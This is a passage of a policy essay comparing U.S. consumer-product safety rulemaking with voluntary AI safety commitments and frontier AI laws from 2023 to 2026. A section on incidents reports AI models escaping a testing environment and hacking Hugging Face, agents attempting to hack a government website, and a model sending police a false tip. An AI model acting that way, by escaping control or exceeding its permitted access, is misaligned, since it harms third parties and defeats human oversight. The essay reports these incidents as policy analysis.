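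The first magnet rule had failed in a similar way. The judges in both cases accepted that the product could kill children but found the Commission's analysis inadequate. A better-staffed agency might have caught the arithmetic errors, so capacity probably mattered here, but even with correct arithmetic, the rule would have needed a longer deadline and full disclosure of the data.

While the Commission was working on its rule, the industry's committee tightened its standard again. From June 2024, the new edition also prohibited free-hanging cords on custom blinds, but still permitted some loops of cord or chain if a device held them in place. The timing suggests that the threat of a federal rule played a part, as Cheit found with gas heaters. The voluntary standard now provides much of the protection the court had struck down, but it is not binding and does not cover blinds already in people's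 homes.

The Commission has another way to make such a standard binding. Under section 15(j) of the CPSA, which Congress added in 2008, it can declare that a product with a visible defect is a "substantial product hazard", so that inspectors can stop it at the border. A companion rule of 2022 did this for window coverings that fail certain parts of the industry's 2018 standard, as CPSC's *Window Coverings 15(j) Rule Business Guidance* explains. To use section 15(j), the Commission has to find that a voluntary standard has worked and that most makers follow it, and nearly the same findings would block a rule under section 9.

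The Commission planned to use this method for custom blinds in fiscal year 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *CPSC Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Plan* (2026). The blinds standard was one of only three new product standards in the plan. CPSC's list of *Federal Register Notices*, which covers April to early August 2026, includes nothing on cords.

### Dressers and the STURDY Act

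Furniture tip-overs also killed young children while a voluntary standard was in place. Children pull out a dresser's drawers and climb them, and the dresser falls on them. The Commission finished its own section 9 rule in the fall of 2022, but Congress intervened that December with the STURDY Act. The act listed what a stability test had to simulate, including a child of up to 60 pounds, a carpeted floor and several loaded drawers open at once. The Commission could adopt a voluntary standard that met these conditions.

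ASTM published a suitable standard in early 2023. Parents Against Tip-Overs, a group of bereaved families, joined the furniture makers' trade association in asking the Commission to adopt it. The Commission did so that April, and the standard took effect on September 1, 2023. Enforcement continues, as CPSC's *FJTJBSI Recalls Six-Drawer Dressers Due to Risk of Serious Injury or Death* (2026) shows. In November 2026 the parents' group objected to another dresser recall, in which owners might wait four months for a remedy, according to Product Safety Letter (2026).

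Dressers and window cords are worth comparing because both killed small children at home, parents organized over both, and the Commission wrote a section 9 rule for each within the same few weeks. Industry fought the cord rule in court, and Congress did not step in. For dressers, industry and parents agreed on a text that Congress had already told the Commission to accept. One comparison cannot separate the effects of the agreement and the statute, and the agreement may have come about because a law was on the way. But the deaths and the parents' campaigns cannot explain the different outcomes, since they were common to both products.

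### Batteries in toys

Reese's Law exempted toys that met the existing toy standard, F963. In January 2023, Commissioner Mary Boyle asked the committee behind F963 to strengthen its battery requirements, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) warned that it might otherwise write its own rule for toys. The committee made changes in the 2023 edition, and the Commission accepted them as an improvement. Seven months later, in August 2024, CPSC's *Safety Standard for Toys* (2024) proposed further requirements to give toys roughly the same protection as remote controls and other household products.

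The table compares the two sets of requirements. The forces come from comments by the toy makers' association and apply to toys meant for children over three.

| Test | F963, 2023 edition | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Heating in an oven | None | Seven hours at 70°C |
| Repeated battery changes | None | Ten |
| Blow to the battery compartment | None | Required |
| Crushing over a large area | None | Required |
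| Screws stay attached | Required; the two sides dispute how laboratories test it | Must survive a pull of 20 newtons for ten seconds |
| Twisting force | 4.2 inch-pounds | 4.4 inch-pounds |
| Pulling force | 15.5 pounds | 16.2 pounds |
| Pressing force | 30.5 pounds | 30.6 pounds |

The Commission found one death and 46 other incidents between 2016 and 2022 in its reports, and 185 cases in its hospital sample. From the hospital cases it estimated that people who had got a battery out of a toy made 4,500 emergency visits over the seven years, or about 640 a year. The coefficient of variation was 0.17, so the 95 percent confidence interval is about 3,000 to 6,000. The estimate excludes cases whose notes did not identify both the source and the type of battery, so the true number is probably higher. In 50 of the nonfatal incidents a compartment broke or came open, and in 20 a screw or other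 fastener failed. In 24, children had been playing together or a younger child had got hold of an older sibling's toy.

The main argument for the rule is consistency. Richard Trumka Jr., one of the commissioners who had supported it, said in CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died* that it would have made toys "as safe as everything else" children get their hands on. Trista Hamsmith, whose daughter's death led to Reese's Law, campaigned for the rule. The incidents involving siblings also suggest that a toy's age label gives little protection in a home with a toddler.

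The Toy Association (2024) replied with 22 pages of objections. Its best point was that the incidents ended in 2022, before the improved edition of F963 became law in April 2024, so none of them could show that the new requirements were inadequate. It also challenged the Commission's examples. One was a fidget spinner that a nine-year-old had opened with his teeth, and the Commission normally classes fidget spinners as general-use products rather than toys. The association counted only two of the five listed toy recalls as recalls of toys, and the others included Halloween window decorations. In the one fatal case, the police could not say how the toddler had found the battery.

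The association also argued that, where the two sets of forces were nearly identical, the Commission had no evidence that its numbers were better. It objected that the label would cover about 10 square inches of a 31-square-inch package front.

These criticisms weaken the Commission's evidence without showing that the current standard is good enough. For each incident, the association wanted proof that the product was a genuine toy with a passing test report, that its compartment had failed, and that every toy of that model had the same fault. Hospital notes almost never contain such information, so no rule could meet that demand. Differences of a few percent in pulling force hardly matter, but the four tests that F963 lacks might. The association thought these tests suited adult products better than toys, whose battery compartments already need a tool to open. But some incidents involved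 screws that no longer held, and changing the batteries ten times would be a reasonable way to check for that fault.

The law also requires less evidence than the association suggested. The association argued that the record did not show an "unreasonable risk of injury", which is the section 9 test. Under section 106 of the CPSIA, the Commission only has to determine that a stricter requirement would further reduce the risk. The association's argument that Congress had deliberately exempted toys was stronger, but the exemption covers standards issued under Reese's Law, and the Commission was using its older power over toys.

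Some dangerous toys would be illegal under either version of the standard, and stricter tests do not help when companies ignore the existing ones. In May 2026, an importer recalled more than 84,700 toys because their batteries violated the existing standard, according to NTD's *More Children's Toys Recalled Over Deadly Battery Hazard* (2026).

The Toy Association asked the Commission in 2025 to withdraw the proposal. The Commission has not withdrawn it or done anything to finish it. The proposal was not among the six the Commission withdrew that August, and the list of notices through early August 2026 contains no final rule. The Commission told CBS News that it measures success by the unsafe products it keeps away from consumers, not by "the number of regulations it enacts". Trumka said the agency's leaders had given in to industry. The association said it did not oppose stricter rules but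 had seen no evidence that the current ones were flawed.

### Three commissioners removed

The toy battery proposal stalled during the largest change in the Commission's membership since Congress created it. By law, the Commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and the president can remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. On May 8, 2025, the White House dismissed two of the three Democrats, Boyle and Trumka, by email without alleging neglect or malfeasance. The agency then stopped the third, Alexander Hoehn-Saric, from doing his job. Earlier that day, the three had voted to keep representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, out of the agency's headquarters, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026).

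A federal judge in Maryland reinstated them on June 13, and the Supreme Court suspended his order on July 23. That left two Republicans, Feldman and Douglas Dziak, who formed a temporary quorum until Dziak resigned on August 22. Just before he left, the two voted to hand nearly all of the Commission's powers to the chairman. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC* (2025) lists these powers, which include publishing proposed and final rules, approving or rejecting revisions of voluntary standards that have become law, and starting recall cases. The firm concluded that the CPSC had in effect become a single-administrator agency.

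Trumka argued that one person could not lawfully pass a rule because the statute requires a quorum. The Commission denied that it was hindered and kept publishing notices. Those from April to early August 2026 covered cribs, toddler beds and infant swings, and included a proposed standard for the lithium-ion batteries in electric bikes and scooters. It is unclear whether such rules would survive a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in 2010 that two members of the National Labor Relations Board could not keep deciding cases under powers that a larger board had delegated to them. That decision depended on the wording of a different statute, but a company challenging one of the Commission's rules could make a similar argument.

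The legal dispute over the removals is now settled. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the 1935 precedent that had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will, and on September 22 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit applied the new decision to the CPSC. A future president of either party can therefore dismiss commissioners over a rule. Because a section 9 rule takes several years, it is now more vulnerable to an election, while a standard written into a statute is less affected.

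The Commission had a quorum again by the time of the ruling. CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) reports that Karen Sessions took office on August 19 and Brien Lorenze, previously the agency's executive director, on September 8. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved them 15 to 13. All three commissioners are Republicans. Product Safety Letter judged that this membership complies with the letter of the 1972 act but breaks a half-century bipartisan tradition.

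### Fewer staff and a smaller budget

The administration also wanted to abolish the Commission as a separate agency and move its work to the Department of Health and Human Services, which would require an act of Congress. According to Consumer Reports' *CPSC Budget Request Would Eliminate Agency, Jeopardize Public Safety*, the request for fiscal year 2026 would cut funding from $151 million to $135 million and staffing from 534 full-time posts to 459. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) noted that the agency had 569 posts in 2023, so the staffing cut over three years would be 19 percent.

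The next budget request repeated both numbers. Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026) reports that the request included no further reduction from 459 staff, which suggests that most of the staff cuts had already happened. A staff of 459 is still larger than the agency had in 2007, when it could not keep up with complaints about Magnetix.

Having fewer staff makes a section 9 rule harder to write, but it does not explain what happened to the toy battery proposal. In August 2025, before Dziak left, he and Feldman approved two other toy rules, on water beads and inflatable neck floats for infants. The previous majority had proposed both in 2024, the same year as the battery rule, and all three used the Commission's power over toys, which requires no comparison of costs and benefits. With the same staff, the two commissioners finished those two rules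 and chose not to finish the battery rule.

One likely reason is that toys with batteries already had to meet detailed requirements, while water beads and neck floats had few or none of their own. Feldman also said that families had written to the Commission about deaths and injuries from water beads, and that neck floats had been linked to several deaths. Industry opposition cannot be the whole explanation, because the Toy Association objected that the water bead and neck float rules ignored work under way at ASTM, and it had said that the proposed limits on water beads amounted to a ban.

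### The value of a child's life

In April 2024 the Commission adopted guidance on how its economists should value preventing a death. They use the "value of a statistical life", which is based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $13 million. Under the guidance, economists should also run a sensitivity analysis, alongside their main calculation, that doubles this value to about $26 million for anyone under 18.

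The Commission announced in August 2025 that it would rescind the guidance, and did so the following February in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The notice says that no other federal agency's guidance values children's lives this way and that the evidence was limited. The evidence came from four surveys, some conducted outside the United States, which asked about illnesses such as cancer, not product injuries. The value would also halve when a person turned 18. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt Law School, opposed the doubling. Lisa Robinson, who had co-written the research behind it, supported the general idea but warned that the size of the difference was uncertain.

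The National Consumers League defended the guidance as sound economics that reflected society's willingness to pay more to protect children. Many parents would probably agree, but the surveys do not show that the right multiple is two. The strongest defense of the guidance is that it used the higher value only to check the main result, which is how an agency should treat an uncertain number.

Doubling the value assigned to preventing a child's death would have made no difference to the battery proposal because, according to the notice, Congress waived the comparison of costs and benefits for toys. It would have changed little for table saws, which mostly injure adults. It could matter a great deal for window cords, where nearly all the benefit comes from preventing the deaths of small children. For a rule that prevented two such deaths a year, economists would count $52 million in benefits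 with the doubling and $26 million without it.

### Enforcement instead of rules

Feldman defends his leadership by arguing that the agency should spend its limited money where federal action clearly saves lives. He pointed out that the Commission had known about lithium-ion battery fires for more than a decade without proposing a standard. Two of the withdrawn proposals, on off-highway vehicles, also duplicated voluntary standards, he said, and the 1981 amendments favor voluntary standards. He sent major rules to the White House for review, which he expected would make them easier to defend in court. It was reasonable to worry about court challenges after the decisions on magnets and window cords.

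He can also cite the Commission's recent actions. The water bead rule limits a bead to 5 mm across when fully swollen, and it covers beads sealed inside other toys, such as squeeze balls. It took effect on March 12, 2026, according to the Canadian Toy Association's *New Toy Safety Regulations Advance in the U.S. and European Union* (2026). The Commission secured a recall of more than five million above-ground pools and announced a record 422 recalls in 2025, compared with the 333 it negotiated in fiscal year 2024 under the previous leadership. It also placed inspectors at three hubs that receive parcels directly from China, where they can stop goods before anyone buys them.

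Feldman did not reject every expensive rule either. In its statement of priorities, the Commission put the benefits of the proposed standard for e-bike and scooter batteries at $100 million a year and the costs at $155 million, although its upper estimate of the benefits was $580 million. It went ahead with the proposal, citing 39 deaths between 2019 and 2023. This decision seems inconsistent with its complaint that earlier rules had imposed unnecessary costs.

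Critics answer that recalls are a poor substitute for standards. Trumka warned that people would be injured or killed because of the agency's inaction, and he counted more than a dozen other proposed rules that had stalled. Along with the saw rule, the Commission withdrew a proposal to limit the propellants in aerosol dusters, which killed more than 1,000 people who inhaled them between 2012 and 2021. A higher number of recalls may mean that the agency is working harder, or that more dangerous products are reaching the shops. Injury data could help to show which, but the Commission is replacing its hospital sample, and too little time has passed for any effect of a withdrawn proposal to appear in the data.

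The Commission has continued to use voluntary standards under its new majority. In November 2026 it was promoting new ASTM requirements for above-ground pool ladders, and Product Safety Letter presumed that this had put off a federal rule.

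## Voluntary commitments by AI developers and the laws that followed, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, no American agency supervised artificial intelligence models the way the Commission supervises toys. The first joint safety rules for frontier models, the most capable ones, were promises developers made to the White House. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to them on July 21, 2023. Eight more signed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in 2024.

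### What the developers promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments:

1. test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, using outside experts as well as staff;
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
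4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognize audio and images made by AI, for example with watermarks;
6. publish a report on each significant new model's abilities, limits and safety tests;
7. give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

An outsider can check whether a company has published a report or set up a reward program, but it is much harder to tell whether it has failed to "prioritize" research. Companies also promised to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but did not say what result would stop them from releasing it. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023.

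The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations covered "substantially the same issues". From the start, the White House called the commitments a first step toward binding obligations.

The second set of commitments came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) announced the first 16 signatories and later added others. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarizes the promises under three outcomes: companies would manage severe risks, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be open about their methods.

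The Seoul text went further than the White House one in an important respect. Each company agreed to set its own thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

### What a frontier AI framework contains

Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. The frameworks use different terms but work in much the same way. The developer names a few severe dangers, usually biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development or escapes control. For each danger, it describes a level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards. It tests new models against these levels, and if a model reaches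 one, it must add the safeguards before going further. These include making the model refuse dangerous requests and making its weights harder to steal.

Anthropic applied this procedure in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It ran the tests itself and judged the results against a threshold it had written. It could no longer rule out that the model could give serious help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, so it turned on the stricter safeguards as a precaution, although it had not established that the model could give such help.

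### Whether companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was just over 50 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

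A zero in this study means that a company disclosed nothing that earned credit. A developer with excellent security might disclose little about it to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories, such as Nvidia and Palantir, were not mainly frontier model developers, so parts of the rubric fit them badly. The scores are better evidence of openness than of safety. But the public could not tell a secretive company from a careless one, which is a serious weakness in a system that relies on promises.

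At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the United Kingdom's new AI safety institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, collects three other ratings. On a tracker of the Seoul commitments, Anthropic received a B– and other leading developers a C or worse. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated companies' risk management and gave the best of them 34 percent. The Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. All three raters favor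 stricter regulation and worked largely from published material, so their grades depend partly on their own views of good practice, but none of the ratings offers much support for the industry's record.

In April 2026, Anthropic provided the best example of a company keeping a costly promise. It had built a model called Mythos that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and it gave access only to selected organizations instead of releasing the model to the public. CSIS notes that this was consistent with the Seoul pledge, but that no authority could have compelled the decision and another company might have chosen differently.

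### Promises that companies weakened

A company can also change a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. In its 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

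OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, when it wrote in its revised framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The argument about competitors is reasonable. The National Commission on Product Safety made much the same point in 1970, when it warned that a firm spending more on safety than its rivals could lose sales. But the argument supports binding every developer better than it supports voluntary commitments. If each company's promise depends on its rivals' behavior, one careless developer can lead all the others to weaken theirs. A company is also most likely to weaken its promise when its model is powerful and rivals are close, which is when the public would most want the promise kept.

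### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature tried to impose much stricter duties first. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

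OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so might give people "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous.

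Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report, which they published in June 2025. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, shows that in July he rebuilt a smaller bill, SB 53, around the report's "trust, but verify" approach and its call for public disclosure.

Wiener's July version of SB 53 required outside evaluations, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Winshell (2025) also reported, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that late amendments narrowed who could claim whistleblower protection. The final text mainly protects employees whose job is to address the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer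 on another team who notices a danger may have to rely on older, general laws. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

### What became binding

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, states the duties of frontier developers in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the act.

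| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same thresholds | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that EU officials designate |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | Largely the same | Evaluate models, reduce severe risks, report incidents and keep models secure |
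| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency | Under the code: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
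| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |

CSIS gives January 2027 as the start date of SB 53, but that is when New York's law takes effect. European officials gave developers two more years to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2026, only three models exceeded SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and about fifteen more fell between that and the European threshold of 10²⁵. On those figures, the European rules covered about six times as many models. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would apply in practice only to OpenAI and xAI, which developed the three models. That is probably too narrow, because outsiders can only estimate how much computing a company used. Anthropic published a framework in December 2025 specifically to comply with SB 53, though none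 of its models was among the three.

The penalties differ even more. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the European maximum is $600 million. The California fine would be 0.005 percent of the company's revenue and would hardly affect it, but bad publicity or a lawsuit in which lawyers cite the violation might.

The European law also covers more kinds of harm. American states define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a few causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU adds risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

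California still has to decide how to carry out its law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's implementation, argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's co-authors, had helped lead Newsom's expert group.

### Following one's own framework or meeting a fixed level

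A toy magnet small enough to swallow is illegal if its flux index is 50 or more. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no comparable limit. They require a large developer to explain in a written framework how it sets its thresholds, tests its models, protects their weights and responds to incidents, and to follow that framework. A company breaks the law if it departs from its framework or makes misleading statements about it, but a lax framework is legal as long as it covers the required subjects.

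SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore permits changes like Anthropic's decision on pausing. Before SB 53, a company could have made such a change without announcing it.

An early dispute shows that compliance with SB 53 can depend on how a company words its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only when a model combined that risk with the ability to act independently for long periods, but it acknowledged that the text was ambiguous. A company that had promised less would not have faced this complaint, so the law gives developers a reason to make modest, vague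 promises.

Supporters of this approach can answer that nobody knows what the fixed level should be. The White House commitments described evaluating models as an open area of scientific inquiry. A legislature that wrote particular tests into law in 2025 might have required developers to keep running them long after new models made them useless. Published frameworks let outsiders compare methods and criticize the weaker ones. These are good reasons to begin with disclosure, but they do not explain why the developer should be the only judge of its own results. SB 53 requires only that companies say whether they used outside evaluators.

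The European system goes somewhat further. The act requires developers to reduce severe risks as well as describe them. Under the code, companies still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they may not go ahead with a model that fails those criteria. The code also calls for outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified experts. Since August 2026, EU officials have had the power to restrict a model or order it off the market. So a European regulator can decide that a company's own standard was too low, which California's attorney general cannot do under SB 53.

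### What drove these laws

The California and New York legislatures passed these laws largely on the basis of forecasts, before any frontier model had caused a catastrophe of the kind the laws describe. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The White House commitments followed within two months. CSIS also notes that some of the same experts were involved in more than one of these efforts. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then led the group that wrote the European code's section on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the European code and the report for Newsom.

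Warnings brought the subject to legislators' attention, but SB 1047 failed despite the same warnings. Its failure shaped the next bill more directly than the warnings did, because Wiener now knew what the governor would not sign. The governor had also commissioned a report that made it easier for him to sign a different bill.

Companies' support also mattered, but it was uneven. Anthropic proposed its own transparency rules in July 2025 and endorsed SB 53 that September, while OpenAI opposed the bill. Several developers had already published frameworks under the Seoul commitments, so SB 53 would require little more of them and might bind a rival that had published nothing. Industry influence is clearer in what legislators removed from the bill, such as the outside evaluations, than in its passage.

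Incidents became important only in 2026, after most of these laws had passed. That summer, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists later disclosures. Transluce, a research lab, reported failed attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website, though it did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. An Anthropic model practicing on randomly chosen webpages sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Critics of the industry said the companies had simply been careless about security.

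California's new law, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face attack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is likely because the law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack hurt nobody physically. The law could therefore exclude the near misses from which regulators might learn most.

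In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In late October, legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing and called for "comprehensive" safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). The incidents are the best explanation for the pressure to extend SB 53, though they cannot explain why the law exists.

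Harm to children had already prompted a separate group of state laws, on companion chatbots, and those laws have a different history.

### Did only the mild bills pass?

CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals "failed to gain traction" while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California and New York fit this pattern. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed the less strict SB 53. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text omits that ban. The two states' final laws are much alike. CSIS suggests that once SB 53 passed, it became the version that other states could most easily copy.

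But both strict bills passed their legislatures, so "failed to gain traction" is not quite right. One governor vetoed the first, and another insisted on rewriting the second. The outcomes depended on two governors, each with a large technology or financial industry in the state, and another governor might have decided differently.

Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, is a more direct problem for the finding because it requires outside evaluation, a requirement that California and New York had both removed. It also places duties on the evaluators, who can be penalized themselves. The European Union is another exception if the claim extends beyond the American states, since its act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any state law and carries far larger fines. But EU negotiators never seriously considered compulsory shutdown powers like those in SB 1047.

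The sample is also small. Of the six state bills that CSIS compared, three had passed by June 2026, one had been vetoed, and two were still pending, in Michigan and Massachusetts. Sponsors usually trade away controversial provisions to win votes, so bills in almost any field tend to become milder before they pass.

"Mirroring industry practice" is also hard to interpret, because companies published their frameworks partly at the request of governments at Seoul, and CSIS describes companies and governments as developing these measures together. A law that copies the frameworks may therefore make binding what officials had already persuaded companies to do. The finding accurately describes what happened in California and New York through 2025, but it is weak evidence that stronger laws cannot pass, especially since the incidents of 2026.

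### The federal bills

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it that summer. In December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court.

Anthropic's Mythos model changed the administration's tone in April 2026. The White House considered requiring government review of models before release, but its June order made review voluntary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI center test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already done. On June 12 the government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

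On June 4, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The two representatives revised the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, had worried about the first draft but called the new one the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

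Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties, which depend partly on revenue and on spending on AI development over the previous three years:

- **Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations** would publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents.
- **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also publish and follow a framework and pay for a yearly independent audit.
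- **Very large developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need continuous assessment by an evaluator that the Commerce Department had licensed.

The bill would go beyond SB 53 in several ways. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with a weak one. Evaluators would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That is a safety standard, but one loose enough that competent evaluators could easily disagree about whether a developer had met it. The summary's definition of a serious incident also includes loss of control even if no one is injured, so it would probably cover an event like the Hugging Face attack.

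Fines for most violations could reach $1 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last up to 45 days after a preliminary finding, or 90 days after a full finding, with the option to renew. A developer that ignored a 90-day order could owe $900 million.

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a Senate bill that would require companies to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Under the proposal, the government could block an unsafe model, and the company could then challenge the decision in court. The senators had not published a text, and they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

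Anthropic was circulating a third version, which Politico published on October 16. It had much in common with the FRONTIER Act, including outside evaluators who would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the main differences.

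| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a federal license | Register and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department issues an order, which the developer can challenge | The department must first persuade a federal court |
| Stricter rules later | The department can set minimum requirements for frameworks | Only Congress can strengthen the rules |
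| State laws on frontier safety | Overridden | Overridden, along with any power of state legislatures or courts to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The court route drew the most anger. The judge would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits.

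One argument for involving a judge is that officials might otherwise use a safety power for political ends. Anthropic had reason to fear this, since the government had restricted two of its models in June. But a court needs time to hear a detailed case, and Anthropic's draft applied only when the danger was already imminent. The FRONTIER Act is meant to address both concerns by letting the department act first and then requiring it to justify the order at a hearing. Even Hashim, a severe critic, thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on the risks of AI that automates AI research.

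Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He also conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

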